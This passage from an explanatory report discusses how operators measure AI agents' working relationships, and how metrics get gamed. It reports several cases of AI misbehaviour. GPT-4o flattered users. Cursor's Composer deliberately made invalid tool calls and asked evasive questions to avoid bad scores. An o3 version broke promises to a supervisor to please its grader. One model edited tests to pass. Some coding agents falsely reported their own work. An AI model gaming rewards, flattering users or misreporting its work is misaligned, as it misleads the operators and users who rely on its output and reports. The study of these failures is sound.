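| Repeat contacts, percentage points | +0.3 (not significant) | +2.3 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Customer rating, points | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.41 | +0.09 |

Ratings of AI-eligible chats fell substantially, even though the chats were shorter and repeat contacts barely changed. An operator would have concluded that the agent was solving problems about as well as people did if it tracked only repeat contacts, but that service had got much worse if it tracked only ratings.

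The 2.3-point rise in repeat contacts was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that repeat contacts did not increase. The uncertainty range runs from a fall of about 0.6 points to a rise of about 5.2, and the rise became significant when Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day. Some customers may also have given up rather than make contact again.

A study of only the agent's own chats would have missed the small improvement in other chats. Wang and colleagues attribute this improvement to workers having more attention to spare. Workers in the agent group switched away from these chats less often and spent six seconds less on other things during each one, compared with an average of 213 seconds. That difference is small, so other causes, such as pay, may have contributed. Workers earned a bonus for quality on these chats, but their payment for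 each AI-eligible chat apparently did not depend on quality.

### Why some takeovers worked better

The agent started 11,069 chats, and human workers took over 65% of them. A monitoring algorithm called in a worker when the customer's problem was beyond the agent's abilities (a *technical escalation*) or when the customer expressed frustration or doubt (an *emotional escalation*). Workers could also take over on their own initiative. Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar one that a control worker had handled alone.

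| Type of chat | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts, percentage points | Rating, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +19.1% | +0.4 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | +40.8% | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 (borderline) | −0.52 |
| No takeover | 3,874 | −64.6% | −0.6 (not significant) | −0.86 |

The percentages for duration are approximations that become inaccurate for large changes. The 64.6% reduction is actually about 48%, and the 40.8% increase is about 50%.

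After technical escalations, customers were as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start, though they had to wait longer. These escalations tended to come early, while customers were still fairly calm and the worker only had to do something the agent couldn't. Emotional escalations came later, after unproductive exchanges had made customers angry, so the worker had to deal with both the original problem and the anger.

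Workers also seem to have tried less hard in these chats. They sent 8.9 messages on average after an emotional escalation, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. A language model graded their messages as showing less effort to gather information and offer solutions, but similar empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation and held back, as in the psychological theory of learned helplessness.

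Some of the evidence for reduced effort is weaker. Workers contributed a smaller share of the exchanges in emotionally escalated chats than in technically escalated ones (43% versus 65%), but mostly because the agent had talked for longer before they joined. The number of exchanges they contributed was nearly the same (5.1 and 5.5).

The agent and the late takeover probably caused only part of the 0.93-point drop, because some of the unhappy customers would have been unhappy with a person too. Alibaba randomised workers, not types of escalation, and the algorithm picked out emotional escalations because the customer was already unhappy. The matched chats had similar customers and issues at the outset, but most of those customers presumably stayed calm.

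Early takeover looks promising but is hard to evaluate. When workers stepped in before the algorithm called them, ratings fell by less and repeat contacts may even have declined. However, Alibaba did not record whether these chats involved technical or emotional problems. If 56% were emotional and the rest technical, that mix alone would produce the 0.52-point drop in ratings, with no benefit from acting early. But the same mix would have raised repeat contacts by about 3.5 points, and they fell by 3.2, so acting early probably did help solve customers' problems. Randomly varying how soon the algorithm calls a worker would settle the question.

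The chats with no takeover are the most puzzling, because customers rated them 0.86 points lower than similar chats with a person but did not come back more often. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the agent's communication style. The agent is more than two years old, so the drop may differ in size for current agents. The experiment's more lasting lesson is that customers can be satisfied even when the takeover rate is high, provided the takeovers come early enough.

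### The people who do not answer

Customers rated only 17% of the Taobao chats. Response rates were similar in the two groups of workers, which makes the comparison more credible, but the customers who responded may still have been unrepresentative. In the matched data, customers rated 23% of the emotional escalations and 15% to 17% of the other types, so angry customers were apparently more willing to give a rating.

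Unequal response rates can change an average rating even when the service stays the same. Suppose 900 customers would give an agent 5 stars and 100 would give it 1 star, for a true average of 4.6. If 15% of the happy customers and 30% of the angry ones respond, the measured average is 4.3. If the operator then makes the rating button more prominent and 30% of both groups respond, the measured average rises to 4.6.

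Surveys of businesses have the same weakness, which can make apparent trends hard to interpret. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked organisations that deploy autonomous agents whether they let some changes to live systems go ahead based on automated tests alone, or were building towards this within a year. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that the share who said yes to either fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. This drop does not necessarily mean that businesses lost a good deal of trust in agents within a month.

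Final decision-makers on AI purchases rose from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August, but this does not explain the fall. They were more permissive than average in both months, so having more of them should have raised the figure. The figure also fell among decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

But the two surveys used separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, and August had only 140 respondents. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which seems too fast for a real change in use and suggests that the groups differed in ways their job titles do not show. The 56% also combines organisations that already allow unreviewed changes (32%) with those that only plan to (24%), so it can fall when organisations delay their plans, even if none withdraws permission.

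Companies may really have become more cautious, and they had reason to. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said an agent or other language-model feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. Surveying the same organisations each month would give much better evidence of a trend, and an operator can easily do this with its own staff.

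### Inferring satisfaction from logs

Researchers can also estimate missing ratings from what people write and do. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) tried this in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each time the agent finished a stretch of work, the interface invited the user to rate it from one to five stars. Of 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users, only about 5% received a rating, and the average was 4.07.

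The researchers used language models and human experts to identify 15 features that might separate good sessions from bad ones. Some concerned the user, such as the tone and number of their messages. Others concerned the agent, such as whether it ignored an instruction or tested its work too little. A third group concerned progress, such as whether the session ended with a *push*, which sends finished code to a shared project. They then trained a statistical model on 1,747 rated sessions to predict the star ratings.

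The user's tone and code pushes were the most useful features, but the predictions were poor. They correlated with the real ratings at 0.29, accounting for about 8% of the variation, and were off by one star on average. Language models given the full sessions did worse, missing by 1.7 to 2.1 stars, mostly because they predicted lower ratings than users gave. Such models are therefore too inaccurate for an operator to determine whether a particular clerk was satisfied on a particular day.

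Weak predictions may still help with averages. Chen and colleagues used a method called prediction-powered inference, which starts from the average of the real ratings and adjusts it:

estimate = average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

Suppose the real ratings average 4.0, and the model predicts an average of 4.2 for the rated sessions and 3.8 for the unrated ones. The estimate should then be below 4.0, because the model predicts lower ratings for the unrated sessions. The size of the adjustment depends on a weight, λ, which reflects how well the predictions follow the real ratings. If λ is 0.5, the estimate is 4.0 + 0.5 × (3.8 − 4.2), or 3.8. If the predictions are useless, λ is zero and the estimate stays at 4.0. The method assumes that rated and unrated sessions differ only by chance. In this study they were similar in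 most respects, but users who gave ratings sent noticeably more messages.

Chen and colleagues then randomly assigned conversations to different versions of the agent. Users were 5.9% more satisfied with Claude Sonnet 4 than with its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.8% less satisfied with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. Showing users the agent's plan raised satisfaction by 3.1%. Making the agent summarise its history sooner saved money without a detectable loss of satisfaction.

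The first of these comparisons was inconclusive with real ratings alone, with a plausible range from −4.0% to 11.8%. Adding the predictions narrowed it to between 2.0% and 8.1%. Across the experiments, the ranges shrank by about 40% on average, which is surprisingly large. By the usual formula, predictions that correlate with ratings at 0.29 should narrow the range by only about 4%, and a 40% reduction would need a correlation of about 0.8. The model may have predicted these sessions unusually well. It may also have been trained on some of the same ratings that its predictions were later used to adjust, which would make the ranges too narrow. An operator that copies the method can avoid this overlap by training the model on one set of sessions and using it on another.

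Users' behaviour helps explain the ratings, but logs of it are easy to misread. People who had GPT-5 sent 32% fewer messages and pushed code 16% less often, which Chen and colleagues interpret as users giving up early. But when the researchers read 20 low-rated sessions, they found users sending more and angrier messages as they tried to recover from failed tests and missing software. A low message count can therefore mean that the agent succeeded quickly or that the user gave up, and a high count can mean enthusiasm or frustration.

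The anger in those 20 sessions usually followed a concrete failure, so expressed frustration is evidence about the work. It is most useful for choosing which sessions a person should read. Standard tests of ability can't replace feedback from users. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven corresponding kinds of task. Some of those comparisons rested on as few as 35 ratings, so the individual results are uncertain.

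### Whose sentiment counts

Customers, workers and operators can reach different verdicts on the same agent because each sees a different part of its work.

| Whose sentiment | What they can judge well | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Costs and results across many tasks | Daily irritations |
| Supervising worker | How much checking and correcting the agent needs | What happens to the work afterwards |
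| Customer | Whether they got help, and how the agent treated them | The operator's rules, and costs to others |
| Affected third party | Harm from a decision that someone else requested | That an agent was involved at all |

In the Taobao experiment, customers gave ratings, but Wang and colleagues had no survey of the workers. They inferred from the number and content of the workers' messages that the workers were discouraged. A short questionnaire after each takeover could have tested this. In 1988, Parasuraman and colleagues similarly advised retailers to combine SERVQUAL with regular employee surveys about what most gets in the way of good service.

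The conflict between operators and customers over refunds can also affect third parties, because an agent that grants every refund might leave a seller to pay for goods that were not faulty. Customers may also prefer flattery to accurate answers. If the operator averaged everyone's ratings into one score, high ratings from customers could hide the objections of a few sellers. It is better to report each group's ratings separately and to look for people who cannot rate the agent, such as a supplier whose invoice it wrongly rejected. Their complaints may reach the firm by telephone and never appear in the agent's log.

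### An agent's reports about its own conditions

An agent can also report problems with its working conditions, such as that two instructions conflict, that it lacks access to a file, or that it finds a task frustrating. The operator can check the first two reports against the instructions and the file permissions. These two can be valuable because the operator is sometimes at fault for a poor working relationship.

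An agent's expressed frustration is much weaker evidence than a person's. Language models learn from human writing and from further training that shapes how they talk about themselves, so an agent can write "I am frustrated" whether or not it has any feelings. The same training could teach it to sound cheerful under impossible instructions. Changing the prompt or the model may therefore change the agent's apparent mood even when its conditions stay the same. Operators should not include such statements in their figures for human sentiment.

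Even factual reports need checking, as the coding agents' false claims about their own work showed. An operator can test an agent's reports by giving it 50 tasks with a planted conflict in the instructions and 50 similar tasks without one. If the agent reports a conflict in 40 of the first group and 2 of the second, its reports are useful for finding bad instructions. If it reports a conflict in 20 tasks from each group, its reports don't help find them, even if they sound sincere.

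## What happens when the measures become targets

Operators usually want to improve their scores on a useful measure. They may set targets for staff, choose between agents by score, or buy from a vendor that trains its models on the same data. Any of these can stop the measure from reflecting the quality of the working relationship, sometimes without anyone meaning to cheat.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

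*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) recounts how two academics separately described the problem in the 1970s. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in Strathern's later paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell, a social scientist, was more concerned with people's behaviour. His law holds that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. For an operator who sets a target for the intervention rate, Goodhart's law predicts that the rate will stop reflecting how well the agent works, and Campbell's law predicts that supervision itself may get worse.

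Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four types of failure. The examples here are invented.

*Regressional* failure occurs because the best score is usually partly due to luck. Suppose a firm tries ten agents on 200 actions each, and every agent would need intervention in 5% of its actions in the long run. The best of the ten will typically have a rate of just under 3% in the trial. If the firm buys that agent, the rate will probably go back to about 5%, and the firm may think the agent has got worse. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this happens with every imperfect measure, because all of them contain some noise.

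*Extremal* failure occurs when a measure moves far outside the range in which people learned to interpret it. A fall in the intervention rate from 8% to 5% may well reflect a better agent, but a fall to 0.1% more likely means that the clerk has stopped checking the agent's work.

*Causal* failure results from the operator's actions. Suppose teams that write clear instructions have both good working relationships and few interventions. If the operator adds a confirmation screen that people must click through to stop the agent, interventions will fall, but the instructions won't be any clearer.

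*Adversarial* failure involves someone with different goals, such as a clerk who earns a bonus for a low intervention rate and approves everything. A bonus for every error caught could also fail, because the clerk could write vague instructions so that the agent made plenty of obvious errors. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a similar story, possibly a legend, in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

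### A lower rate from worse supervision

A target for interventions is easy to meet in the wrong way. Under the intervention-rate formula, the builder could lower the intervention rate by halving the agent's error rate, from 10% to 5%, or by halving the clerk's catch rate, from 30% to 15%, which would let more errors through.

| Per 1,000 actions | At the start | Agent makes half as many errors | Clerk catches half as many errors |
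|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Errors missed | 70 | 35 | 85 |
| Correct actions interrupted | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| All interventions | 48 | 34 | 33 |

The rate falls from 4.8% to 3.4% if the agent's error rate halves and to 3.3% if the clerk's catch rate halves, so a careless clerk produces a slightly better score than an improved agent does. But missed errors halve in the first case and rise by about a fifth in the second. Carelessness is also much easier, since the clerk can halve the catch rate in an afternoon by reading faster, while halving the error rate may take a new model.

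*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how the gap between the measure and the true goal is distributed. Harm is more likely when the distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are not especially rare. Intervention rates probably fall under the strong version, because an operator who approves everything gets a perfect score however bad the agent is.

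### How staff and managers improve the figures

Reading less of the agent's work is only one way to improve a measure. A clerk who accepts the agent's tax code and later corrects it in the accounts leaves no override in the log. Staff who decide when to send a satisfaction survey can raise the average rating by deliberately not sending it to angry customers.

A published figure can differ greatly from people's experience without anyone falsifying it. For example, the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, publishes an "average speed of answer" for its public phone line. *SSA's Telephone Metrics*, a December 2025 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, explains that callers who accept the initial offer of a callback are counted as waiting zero minutes. According to KFGO, the published average was 15.9 minutes. People who took a callback waited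 an hour and 51 minutes for it, and those who stayed on the line waited 59 minutes. If those two groups account for the whole average, about 73% of callers took the callback, and callers waited an average of about 97 minutes to speak to someone.

The average also leaves out about 25 million calls in the 2025 financial year that ended without service, for instance because the caller hung up, missed the callback or found every line busy.

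The Social Security Administration emphasised in a press release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), that the auditors had confirmed its figures as accurate. They were accurate under the agency's definition, which has some justification, since people waiting for a callback can do other things. But the agency also had a reason to prefer a low number. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) says the agency's head told lawmakers that it had changed its wait-time measures to avoid discouraging people from calling.

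A firm whose AI agent answers customers could similarly improve its takeover rate by counting customers who give up on the agent as ones who needed no human help. Fox News reports that the Social Security Administration's automated systems handled nearly 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000 a year earlier. That figure measures workload, and the agency would need other evidence to know how many of those callers got what they wanted.

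Workplace targets for AI use led to more obvious gaming. Several large companies began to track how many tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, each employee used. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a leaderboard that a Meta employee built to rank about 85,000 colleagues, who used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Amazon staff reportedly ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking.

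In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely interviewed people who had inflated their AI use. An engineer at Microsoft didn't want to seem to use too little AI, so they asked it questions that the documentation would have answered faster and had it build prototypes of features that nobody planned to use. Salesforce showed employees a minimum expected spend, and some looked up their colleagues' spending so they could aim slightly above the average.

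Employees may feel pressure even without a formal target. Amazon said that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several employees thought managers watched the counts anyway. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta had told staff "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation that year. According to Fortune (2026), companies had scrapped the tracking by July, and an Amazon executive had told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

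These accounts rely heavily on anonymous employees, so they do not show how common the gaming was. The leaderboards may also have done some good. DORA, a research programme on software teams, accepts that leaderboards can encourage hesitant developers to try new tools.

Token counts measure use, not the quality of a relationship, but inflated use also distorts relationship measures. Suppose an engineer intervenes in 20 of 200 real sessions, a rate of 10%. If the engineer adds 100 throwaway sessions and ignores the results, the rate falls to 6.7%.

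### Product design

Vendors can also improve the figures without making the agent better. In the invoice example, agent B asked three questions, all about changed bank details. If the vendor removed those questions, the clerk would save three minutes, and satisfaction would probably not fall until a payment went to a fraudster.

Reports that leave out doubts can also lower the intervention rate. A report that lists 38 matched invoices and two doubtful tax codes prompts the clerk to make two corrections. A report that lists all 40 invoices as matched prompts none, so the more honest agent gets the worse intervention rate.

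Targets could also encourage flattery. At Taobao, customers rated chats lower when the agent handled them, although repeat contacts did not rise significantly. A vendor that wanted higher ratings might find it easier to change how the agent talks to customers than to improve its answers.

This can happen without anyone planning it. A vendor that tests 20 small changes on users and keeps those that raise ratings will probably keep some that please users without helping them, along with some that do help. There is little published evidence on how often this happens. The best-documented case, an update to ChatGPT, involved both training and a decision about what to release.

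### Training on approval

In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's responses and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the score depends on people's approval, the model learns to produce whatever wins approval, as in the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how turning a measure into a target contributed to a failure. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

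The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI's usual tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn.

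The OpenAI case shows that ratings can look good while a model gets worse. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the change, because OpenAI altered several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The case also involved a general chatbot that many people used for personal advice. A clerk who discovers a week later that an agent entered the wrong tax code has a better chance than those users of noticing that a pleasant agent is unreliable.

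Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give a reason to expect this problem with user ratings. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which a user might form false beliefs, hand over a moral judgment to Claude, or let Claude make or script a personal decision. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

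Users also gave above-average ratings when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. They gave well below-average ratings when they had acted or made a judgment against their own values, probably because many of them expressed regret in the conversation. People seem to penalise harm they have noticed. An operator could therefore ask for a second rating once the consequences of the agent's work are known, for example after suppliers have received their payments.

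The study is limited as evidence about work because it covers consumer conversations that people chose to rate, and it mostly measures the potential for harm. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and we cannot know how the same users would have rated a less accommodating response.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would amplify the preference. Developers often train AI models using rewards from a preference model, which predicts the responses people would favour. The researchers took 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering responses, generated 32 responses to each, and had a preference model pick the best from samples of increasing size. Choosing from a larger sample barely changed the share of disempowering responses. This preference model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, which may have offset some of the bias in raw ratings,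 but it did not reliably discourage disempowerment.

### Training on what users do

Developers can also reward a model for users' actions, which may seem harder to influence with flattery. Cursor, which makes coding software, trains its Composer model on signals that resemble measures of rework and pushback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor releases a version of the model, converts users' reactions into rewards, and can release an updated version about five hours later. In a trial, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

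Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to use a tool, so the model began to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was making far fewer edits and changed the reward.

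An agent that learns to avoid blame by asking more questions is an especially awkward case for an operator, who could mistake the questions for a sign that the agent recognises its own uncertainty.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users, because people who need to get work done will notice it. This argument is fair for broken tools but weaker for defects that users rarely look for, such as security holes. The trial results do not settle whether they are right, because kept edits and fewer complaints are the kinds of reaction that the training rewards.

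Besides learning individual tricks, a model may learn a general habit of pursuing the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether training produces this habit. Ordinary tests cannot reveal it when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a model will behave the same way whether it follows the grader or the developer.

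The researchers therefore changed what the model believed by training two copies on invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The difference between the copies shows how much the model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards.

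| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. The effect of disagreements between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed fairly stable. In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

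The o3 evidence comes from a single training run without safety training. Most of the tasks were short, and the trend was weak or uncertain on some of them. The grader was automated, so the study does not show that training on people's approval would have the same effect. If it did, an operator could not assume that good relationship scores reflected a good relationship, because an agent might ask sensible questions and report its errors only where it expected this behavior to be measured.

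### Safeguards and their costs

Operators can make cheating harder by pairing measures that are difficult to game at the same time. Interventions fall whether the builder's agent gets better or the clerk stops reading. If the agent has improved, the catch rate stays about the same and later rework falls. If the clerk has stopped reading, the catch rate also falls, and rework rises when suppliers start to complain.

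The choice of measures matters more than the number. Manheim points out that testing pupils in more subjects does not prevent cheating in tests. Interventions and satisfaction ratings would similarly make a poor pair, because an agent could improve both by flattering the operator. Each extra measure also costs money and gives people something else to game, and staff with many targets may not know which to pursue.

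There is little direct evidence that pairing works, but the GPT-4o case suggests that it works only if the second measure can change the decision. The expert testers' doubts conflicted with the users' ratings and turned out to be justified, but OpenAI based its decision on the ratings. The company has since promised to block releases over this kind of concern even when user trials look good.

A larger set of measures can still have a gap. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes 16 measures for medical AI systems, three for each of four layers and four for the system as a whole. The measures of human supervision are the average time per reviewed case, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change, and the share of cases sent to reviewers that are critical. Other measures include how closely the AI's stated confidence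 matches its accuracy and how often it stays within its permitted powers.

None of the 16 measures tracks how often reviewers catch the AI's errors. A doctor who approved everything unread would reduce both review time and overrides, which could look like progress. This matters because the framework would give the AI more freedom as evidence of its reliability builds up, including the outcomes of reviews. Zabolotnii and colleagues describe their measures as a conceptual starting point that still needs testing, and have not yet set acceptable thresholds. Hospitals could reasonably use the list to decide what to record, but not yet to decide how much an AI system may do alone.

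Random audits would expose the careless doctor. If the builder's clerk misses 85 errors in 1,000 actions and a colleague rechecks a random 5% of the actions, the colleague has almost a 99% chance of seeing at least one of them. But a given fraudulent payment has only a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the firm should check large payments separately. The main drawback is the time the colleague spends rechecking. The Social Security audit is some evidence that independent checks work, since it showed what the published average left out.

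Unannounced planted errors measure the catch rate directly and, as the airport research suggests, can help people stay alert. But they may damage staff's trust in their employer, and Manheim warns that secret measures tend to become known over time. The catch rate can also become a bad target. A clerk who stopped half of all actions at random would catch about half of the planted errors without reading anything, so the operator needs to track needless interventions too.

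Another option is to keep relationship data out of training and pay. This removes much of the incentive to game the data, but it might also slow the vendor's improvements to its agent, since OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A compromise would be to train on some measures and reserve others as a check. An operator would need the vendor's agreement, and would find it hard to verify that the vendor had complied. Employees may also be hard to convince that the data won't affect their pay, as Amazon found with its token counts.

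Operators can also limit how much they reward a measure, for example by setting a minimum standard instead of rewarding every improvement. Manheim notes that limits can become targets too. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as possible.

The least coercive safeguard is to use a measure to prompt questions rather than to rank people. Shopify, an e-commerce company, built a token leaderboard in 2025 and later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Its head of engineering asks the heaviest users what they are doing, which would make pointless use embarrassing. When someone's spending suddenly jumps, the company also cuts off their access until they confirm it was deliberate. Shopify told Gergely that this had caught runaway agents and revealed bugs in its systems. This is the company's own account,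 with no comparison group, but a ranking would not have provided the benefits it reported.

Inquiry takes managers' time, and later managers may not keep to the original purpose. Manheim gives the example of a phonics check in British schools. Researchers had found it useful for identifying children at risk of reading problems, but it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools.

### The alternative of anecdote

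A firm that distrusts all these measures still has to decide which agents to keep and how closely to supervise them. Without figures, it will probably rely on whichever clerk complains most or on a vendor's success stories. People can game these impressions too. Manheim notes that when employers rely on personal judgment, employees may curry favour or try to look busier than they are.

The testers who had a vague sense of unease about the GPT-4o update were right, but one success does not show that such unease is generally reliable or that judgment is better than measurement. The case is well known because the update failed, and OpenAI does not report how often its testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine.

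Outsiders can also examine how a measure is defined. The Social Security Administration's average waiting time was misleading, but auditors could identify the callers it counted as waiting zero minutes. In 2025 the agency stopped publishing 34 other measures, some of which people could use to see how long they would wait. *How long will you wait for Social Security help?* (2025) reports that members of Congress and campaigners accused the agency of misleading the public, and says that nobody knows the real waiting time.

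An operator can usually drop a target and keep the measure. If a bonus for few interventions leads the builder's clerk to approve payments without reading them, the firm should end the bonus but keep counting interventions, because a sudden fall in the count would still be a good reason to check the clerk's work.
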